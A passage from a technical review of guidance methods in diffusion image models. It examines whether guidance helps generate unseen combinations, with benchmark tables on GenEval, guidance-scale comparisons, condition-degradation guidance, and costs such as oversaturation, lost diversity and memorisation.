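*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* found a similar pattern in scenes with several objects. Its models trained on a ten-by-ten grid of combinations with some diagonals missing. Accuracy on the missing combinations fell as more diagonals were left out, and larger training sets only partly offset the drop. This drop was smallest for assigning colours to objects and largest for spatial relations.

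With half the combinations missing, the models tended to confuse similar colours or to draw one object too many or too few, while their errors in spatial relations had no clear pattern. If guidance can help with unseen combinations by amplifying a partly correct response, it seems more likely to help with colour and count, where the errors were near misses, than with spatial relations.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found that covering more combinations in training also helps vision models beyond image generators. As coverage grew, the models came to represent each combination as a sum of separate parts, one for each concept. A model with this structure can handle every combination after training on only a few.

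### Steering toward two labels at once

The strongest evidence that guidance can take a model outside its training data comes from Deschenaux and colleagues. They trained a model on 60,000 faces, all either clearly smiling or clearly unsmiling, and it generated faces with mild smiles. They call this zero-shot interpolation.

Their main method used classifier guidance toward both labels at once. If the classifier gives an image a probability p of smiling, the two guidance terms together weight it by

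[p × (1 − p)]^λ

where λ is the guidance strength. The product is largest at p = ½. At λ = 3.5, an image the classifier finds perfectly ambiguous has about 36 times the weight of one at p = 0.9. At λ = 30, it has about 20 trillion times the weight. More guidance therefore pushes samples harder toward the gap in the training data.

Deschenaux and colleagues had a separate classifier rate how strongly each generated face smiled, then compared the ratings with an even spread from no smile to a full one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from that even spread (0 would be a perfect match) was 3.5 without guidance, 0.61 at λ = 30 and 0.19 at λ = 75. Higher guidance strengths also produced more damaged images. Precision, measured against real mild smiles, fell from 0.80 at λ = 30 to 0.65 at λ = 100.

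A few mild smiles might have slipped into the training set, though the researchers used several classifiers to filter them out. They avoided this problem in a simpler experiment by training a model on images of a small white circle that was always in the left or right fifth of the picture. Guidance toward both "left" and "right" put the circle in the middle region, which was empty in the training images, 78% of the time, averaged over ten classifiers. About 4% of the generated images had either no circle or two circles. The model clearly produced positions absent from its training data, although position may be an easy property for a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image.

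Deschenaux and colleagues also tried a classifier-free version, which averages the conditional scores for the two labels and moves that average away from the unconditional score. If the labels are equally common and the scores exact, then

average conditional score − unconditional score = (½ − p) × (score for smiling − score for not smiling)

When a noisy image looks more like a smiling face, p is above ½ and the difference points toward not smiling. When it looks less like one, p is below ½ and the difference points toward smiling. The difference is zero at p = ½, and a larger scale strengthens the pull toward that point.

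The results agree with this. The classifier-free samples included intermediate smiles and hardly any at either extreme. They appear only as a histogram, though, with no comparison of different scales. (The formula in the paper has 1 − λ where the usual one has 1 + λ, which is probably a misprint.)

Ordinary guidance has only one label, so it generally pushes the other way, away from class boundaries. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* found this push with classifier-free guidance too, at a scale of only 2.5. Raising the scale on "smiling" to get a mild smile would probably produce a broader grin.

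Steering toward two labels can also blend them when the request is for one or the other. *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (2026) tested requests joined by "or", such as a red or yellow object. With constant guidance weights, the model tended to mix the two colours and produce orange. Orange was itself a valid condition for the model, so this mistake did not produce a colour that was new to it. With higher weights, the images matched the requests better overall but were less varied.

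### When the guide knows something the model doesn't

Mild smiles lie between two things the model had learned. Deschenaux and colleagues also tried to generate something outside that range: faces with green lips, which were absent from the diffusion model's training data. They painted green patches over the lips in ordinary photographs and trained a classifier to recognise the edited images. The diffusion model produced green lips when guided by this classifier, though the patch was sometimes off-centre.

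The classifier had learned about green lips from the painted photographs, so guidance added information the diffusion model lacked. Ordinary classifier-free guidance has no outside source, because both predictions come from the same network. Deschenaux and colleagues consider extrapolation without new examples an open problem. They suggest it would need a diffusion model that can produce very unfamiliar images and a reliable way to guide it toward them.

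Users may also not notice when a request is beyond what the model can generate. Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret argue in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) that flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models, tend to give plausible results even for invalid conditions. They attribute this to the smoothness of neural networks, the same property that lets a model handle a request for a small blue circle.

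Their solution is to train the model to follow curved sampling paths when the condition is invalid and nearly straight ones when it is valid. A strongly curved path is then a sign that the condition may be invalid. This could be hard to apply to image guidance, because guidance also curves sampling paths. The training also treats conditions just outside the familiar ones as invalid, so it might make a model less likely to generate new combinations.

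### Sizes requested in words

The circle models receive size as a number, while text-to-image models get it from a sentence. Sethi and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by replacing the number with a sentence, which CLIP, a fixed text encoder, converted into an embedding. The model still drew every training size correctly, but accuracy on unseen sizes within the training range fell from 96.8% to 13.3%, and outside the range it fell to zero. This was a single training run, but the drop is very large.

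They also prompted eight pre-trained text-to-image models to generate simple red shapes on a white background. FLUX.2 klein did best on three of the four properties, getting the position right in 89.4% of images, the arrow direction in 74.4% and the number of circles in 58.0%. None of the eight did better than chance on size. When the requested diameter increased by 100 pixels, the circles grew by only about 1 to 8 pixels.

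The requested circles spanned 10% to 90% of the picture's width, and large training sets surely contain round objects across that range. The models can probably draw circles of these sizes but don't connect the words to them. Even the strongest response would have to be about thirteen times as large to match the request, and people rarely use guidance scales that high.

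## Does guidance improve composition in large text-to-image models?

Turning on guidance makes large text-to-image models much better at drawing the objects, colours and numbers in a prompt. Raising the guidance scale above its usual setting seems to add little further improvement, though few researchers have measured this. These results can't show whether guidance creates combinations a model hasn't learned, because outsiders rarely know what these models were trained on.

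### What a right or wrong picture can show

*DRM* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning image models with a learned reward, includes an example prompt for a black kite and a green bear. The model got the bear's colour wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. Unlike a small blue circle in the circle task, a green bear may not be a new combination, since the training data may well include green toy bears.

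A wrong picture is ambiguous too, because the model may have an ability that the prompt doesn't bring out. *GEAR* (2026) tested two image generators on short prompts and on longer versions that a language model had written. Without guidance, the longer prompts raised one generator's score from 0.14 to 0.31 and the other's from 0.16 to 0.34. The networks hadn't changed, so the short prompts must have left some of their ability unused. (These generators predict image tokens one after another instead of removing noise.)

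### How benchmarks score composition

Those scores come from GenEval, a set of 553 prompts in six categories: single objects, two objects, counting, colour, position, and colour attribution, where each of two objects has its own colour. According to *Lens* (2026), the scoring software detects and outlines the objects, classifies their colours and compares their positions. *Lens* uses a language model to rewrite the prompts before testing, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of models tested on the original prompts.

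*Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) notes that T2I-CompBench is about ten times as large, with 5,700 prompts. A model that answers questions about images scores colour, shape and texture, while an object detector scores spatial relations and number. CLIPScore measures other relations, such as actions.

Spatial relations are still difficult. In *Draw and Tell* (2026), the base version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5) scored 28.1 out of 100 for relations such as left and right. Fine-tuning with the paper's method raised this to 35.0, but a control model with ordinary fine-tuning came within about one point of that, so most of the improvement came from further training in general.

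GenEval is now a poor test of the best systems. *EPIC* (2026) describes it as largely saturated and reports that its software rejects many correct images. Of 227 rejected images, GPT-5.5 judged 190 correct. The audit covered only rejected images, so it does not show how many incorrect images pass. *EPIC* relies mainly on a replacement, GenEval 2.

The benchmark *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) keeps generating new prompts, so developers can't tune their models to a fixed list. *Everything in Its Place* (2026), another benchmark, has a multimodal model answer ten questions about the spatial content of each image. Qwen-Image scored 60.6% on it overall, but only 28.6% on comparisons and 30.8% on objects that partly hide one another.

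*DraCo* (2025) uses GenEval++, a harder version of GenEval with stricter scoring, and ImagineBench, which tests unusual pairings of objects and attributes. ImagineBench comes closest to testing unseen combinations, but an unusual pairing may still be in the training data.

### With and without guidance

*Revisiting Classifier-Free Guidance Methods in Latent Diffusion Models* (Sergievskii, Turevich and Kastryulin, 2026) tested two models with and without guidance, keeping the prompts, random seeds and number of steps the same. The guided runs used s = 4 for SD3.5 Medium and s = 7 for the 4-billion-parameter base version of FLUX.2 klein. The table gives GenEval scores as percentages.

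| Category | SD3.5, off | SD3.5, on | FLUX.2 klein, off | FLUX.2 klein, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 76.7 | 100 | 80.0 | 98.8 |
| Two objects | 50.0 | 83.3 | 24.2 | 88.9 |
| Counting | 19.4 | 48.4 | 22.5 | 78.8 |
| Colour | 41.9 | 80.6 | 59.6 | 86.2 |
| Position | 9.7 | 22.6 | 12.0 | 56.0 |
| Colour attribution | 22.6 | 58.1 | 9.0 | 63.0 |

The average gains are 29 and 44 percentage points, far more than the margin of error of about 3 points. The scores for individual SD3.5 categories are less certain. They are all multiples of 1/30 or 1/31, which suggests that each category has only about thirty prompts.

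Some of the gain comes from better drawing in general. With guidance off, both models failed at least a fifth of the single-object prompts, where there is nothing to combine.

A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose a model colours each of two objects correctly as often as it does a single object, and that the two outcomes are independent. The colour-attribution score should then be the square of the colour score. For SD3.5, this gives 18% without guidance and 65% with it, reasonably close to the measured 23% and 58%. Guidance may therefore have raised the colour-attribution score just by making the model more reliable on each object.

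For FLUX.2 klein, the same calculation predicts a score of 36% without guidance, but the model scored only 9%. With guidance, the prediction is 74% and the model scored 63%. In this model, guidance also seems to have reduced a problem specific to pictures with two objects. The problem was probably often a missing or unrecognisable object, since the unguided model passed only 24% of the two-object prompts, compared with the 64% predicted from its single-object score.

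Both models sometimes succeeded without guidance in every category, so guidance made correct images more common, as the amplification view predicts. Category averages can't show whether guidance ever produces a correct image for a prompt the model always gets wrong without it. A stronger test would apply guidance to prompts for which hundreds of unguided images are all wrong.

Changing the starting noise can achieve part of the effect of guidance. *Noise-Level Diffusion Guidance* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 on T2I-CompBench. Guidance at a scale of 7.5 raised the colour score from 0.31 to 0.54 and the spatial score from 0.04 to 0.18. Refining the starting noise without guidance raised the same baseline scores to 0.41 and 0.10, but refining it with guidance on made almost no difference. The model could evidently produce more correct images from the same prompts if it started from more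 suitable noise.

### Where the gain stops

Few studies vary the guidance scale on a large model and report binding, counting and position separately. *Guidance Matters* (2026) comes closest. It tested SDXL at nine scales to compare ordinary guidance with newer methods. The table gives GenEval percentages.

| Guidance scale (s) | Counting | Position | Colour attribution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
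| 5.5 | 37.7 | 10.9 | 26.9 | 55.8 |
| 6.13 | 42.5 | 9.0 | 28.0 | 56.9 |
| 6.19 | 41.3 | 9.0 | 26.0 | 56.1 |
| 7.36 | 43.8 | 10.0 | 26.0 | 57.5 |
| 7.62 | 48.8 | 12.0 | 25.0 | 58.5 |
| 8.28 | 47.5 | 9.0 | 27.0 | 57.2 |
| 8.81 | 48.8 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 58.1 |
| 14.12 | 46.3 | 12.0 | 31.0 | 59.6 |
| 16.05 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 25.0 | 56.5 |

Counting improves up to a scale of about 8, then falls back to its starting level at 16. Colour attribution shows no trend, and position hardly changes until the last row. These categories have only 80 to 100 prompts each, so chance could move a score by 3 to 6 points. The rows may also use different samplers, because each scale was chosen to match a different rival method. Even so, raising the scale above 5.5 brings no gains comparable to those from switching guidance on.

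A second test in *Guidance Matters* used a broader benchmark, OneIG-Bench, and varied the guidance scale in steps of 0.5. SDXL's score for matching the prompt rose from 0.564 at a scale of 5.5 to 0.594 at 8, then stayed level up to 10. The variety of its images fell at every step.

The best guidance scale depends on the model. In *GEAR*, scores on DPG-Bench, which uses long and detailed prompts, peaked at a scale of 16 for one generator and 18 for the other. *GEAR* notes that a well-trained model rarely needs such high scales. A model that responds weakly to its prompts has more to gain from amplification, which could explain why the scores peaked so high on the scale.

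The best guidance scale also depends on the measure. For SD3.5 Medium, Backour and colleagues found that FID and a similar measure based on a different image network were both best at scales well below the published one. Neither measures whether an image matches its prompt, so they would be a poor way to choose a scale for composition.

Image damage is one possible reason the gain stops. Adaptive projected guidance is designed to prevent it by reducing the part of the guidance update parallel to the conditional prediction. Sergievskii and colleagues ran it at s = 7 on SD3.5 and s = 10 on FLUX.2 klein, well above their scales for ordinary guidance. GenEval rose by only 1.6 and 0.6 points, within the margin of error. Preventing damage was therefore not enough for a higher scale to clearly improve composition.

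They tested seven other alternatives to ordinary guidance, and none improved the GenEval score on both models. Self-attention guidance, which contrasts the normal prediction with one from a blurred input, gained 6 points on SD3.5 but lost 2.4 on FLUX.2 klein.

### Subtracting a degraded prompt

Condition-Degradation Guidance changes what the sampler subtracts. Han, Zhang and Wang introduced it in *Guiding Diffusion Models with Semantically Degraded Conditions* (2026). They argue that the null prompt is too different from a real one, so ordinary guidance mixes corrections to the content with changes in style and structure. Their method subtracts the prediction for a degraded version of the same prompt:

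guided prediction = ε(xₜ, c) + (s − 1) [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, degraded c)]

By default, the method degrades the prompt by replacing all its content tokens, which carry the words, with the corresponding tokens from the null prompt. It keeps the padding and special markers, which have no meaning of their own but absorb information about the whole prompt as the network processes it.

To see what survives, Han and colleagues generated images from degraded prompts alone. For the prompt "a cat sleeping on a couch", replacing more of the content tokens removed the sleeping and the couch. The cat disappeared only when they also replaced the other tokens. The default method therefore contrasts the full prompt with something close to just "a cat". This is similar to the circle calculation, where "large red" was a better base than the average image.

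How well the image matches the prompt depends on which tokens are replaced. In a test on Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), replacing tokens at random without separating the groups scored 83.6 for prompt matching, compared with 91.4 for ordinary guidance. Versions that replaced content tokens before others scored about 92.2.

Han and colleagues tested the method on SD3, SD3.5, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image. The table gives results from GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts from professional designers. Each score is the average probability, as a percentage, that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. The first number is for ordinary guidance and the second for the new method.

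| Skill | SD3 | SD3.5 | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 77.2 → 77.6 | 78.0 → 79.2 | 76.0 → 76.3 | not reported |
| Counting | 76.0 → 76.5 | 76.5 → 77.9 | 75.2 → 75.0 | not reported |
| Spatial relations | 78.7 → 79.8 | 79.7 → 80.7 | 77.5 → 77.6 | 83.3 → 83.8 |
| Comparing objects | 74.1 → 74.9 | 73.7 → 76.1 | 73.0 → 73.5 | 80.2 → 80.2 |
| Telling similar objects apart | 77.2 → 78.3 | 75.1 → 78.7 | 75.4 → 76.2 | 83.4 → 83.5 |

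Most of the gains are small. The largest, 3.6 points, is for SD3.5 on telling similar objects apart, the task where a close contrast should help most. FLUX.1-dev gains little, which Han and colleagues attribute to its guidance distillation. They also ran that model at half its usual resolution to save computation.

The method also improved FID, from 35.7 to 34.1 on SD3 and from 42.5 to 39.0 on Qwen-Image. It adds almost no computation because it still needs only two predictions per step.

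### Whether ordinary guidance leaves ability unused

The comparison keeps the network's weights and the user's prompt the same, so the network was able to produce any combination that appears only with the degraded prompt. In that limited sense, the gains are evidence of an ability that ordinary guidance didn't bring out at the tested scale.

The earlier circle calculation shows how this could happen. When a model's response to "small blue" has a blueness of only 0.2, ordinary guidance at s = 3 lowers it to −0.07. If the degraded prompt gives a blueness of 0.1, subtracting that instead raises the result to

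0.2 + 2 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.4

But if removing the word "blue" makes no difference to the colour, this contrast can't add blue either. The degraded prompt can only bring out a weak response that the model already has and that ordinary guidance suppresses.

It's less clear that the measured gains come from this effect. Han and colleagues used the same nominal scale for both methods, for example 7 on SD3 and 3.5 on SD3.5. The degraded prompt is closer to the full prompt than the null prompt is, so the difference between predictions is probably smaller than with the null prompt. If it were half as large and pointed the same way, a nominal scale of 7 would be equivalent to ordinary guidance at 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4. Weaker guidance could explain part of the better FID, and the best ordinary scale for composition might not be 7.

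*Guidance Matters* offers a way to check this. It projects a method's total change to the unconditional prediction onto the usual guidance direction, ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ). The length of this projection divided by the length of that difference is the method's effective guidance scale. Researchers can then compare the method with ordinary guidance at that scale.

To demonstrate the problem, the paper uses a deliberately unimpressive method that also weakens the prompt, in this case by replacing half its tokens at random. On one set of SDXL prompts, this method beat ordinary guidance at a scale of 5.5 in 57% of automatic comparisons, averaged over five measures. But its effective scale was 8.27, and it won only 48% of comparisons against ordinary guidance at that scale. Random replacement is cruder than Han and colleagues' method, so this result doesn't show that their gains would vanish too. A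 comparison at matched effective scales would test that.

Han and colleagues do offer evidence that their method changes more than the scale. They estimated the main directions in which conditional predictions vary across many prompts, then measured how much of each guidance signal lay along them. Ordinary guidance overlapped substantially with these directions early in sampling, while the signal from their method hardly did. Changing the scale alone could not produce that difference, but this doesn't show that the smaller overlap causes better composition.

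The fine-tuning results in *DRM* suggest that ordinary sampling leaves much more room for improvement. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained only on human preferences raised SD3.5 Medium's GenEval scores from 0.50 to 0.80 for counting and from 0.52 to 0.70 for colour attribution. This training uses images the model generates itself, so it depends on the model sometimes getting them right. But it also changes the weights, and after many updates the model may be able to draw things it couldn't before.

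### What high scales cost

High guidance scales oversaturate colours, and automatic measures can give the damaged images higher scores. *Guidance Matters* compared SDXL at guidance scales of 5.5 and about 15. At the higher scale, the average score from HPS v2, a model trained to predict human preferences, rose from 28.5 to 29.3. A separate aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt, fell from 6.11 to 5.99. For one prompt, an astronaut riding a horse, the HPS v2 score kept rising up to a scale of 20 despite visible damage to the image.

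Better prompt matching could explain part of that rise, so the researchers also changed the saturation of 20 real photographs without changing their content. The HPS v2 score increased significantly with saturation for 14 of them. A higher preference score at a higher guidance scale is therefore weak evidence of better composition.

The loss of variety is easier to measure. On OneIG-Bench, SDXL's diversity score fell from 0.440 at a guidance scale of 5.5 to 0.404 at 10. The pull toward a single outcome that Pfrommer and colleagues describe may partly explain this drop.

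Less variety also makes retrying a difficult prompt less useful. If a model gets a prompt right 58% of the time and its attempts are independent, four attempts give a 97% chance of at least one correct image. If the four images are nearly identical, the chance stays close to 58%. Benchmarks that average over single images don't measure this effect.

Guidance may also make a model more likely to copy its training images. *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (2024) attributes copying to an "attraction basin", a set of noisy images from which sampling leads to a memorised picture. Inside the basin, the conditional and unconditional predictions differ strongly, and guidance multiplies the difference. With guidance off, the difference drops at some point during sampling, which the researchers interpret as the sample leaving the basin, but with guidance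 on throughout, the sample stays inside.

Their remedy is to leave guidance off until the difference drops. They therefore trace the problem to applying guidance too early, which does not show that copying increases steadily with the guidance scale. Some of their experiments used a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned on a comparatively small set of images, where memorisation is more likely than in the original model.

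Delaying guidance could make composition worse, because the layout forms in the early steps, when adding scores also helped most in the two-digit experiment. A delay long enough to prevent copying might skip guidance in the steps where it would have added a missing object.
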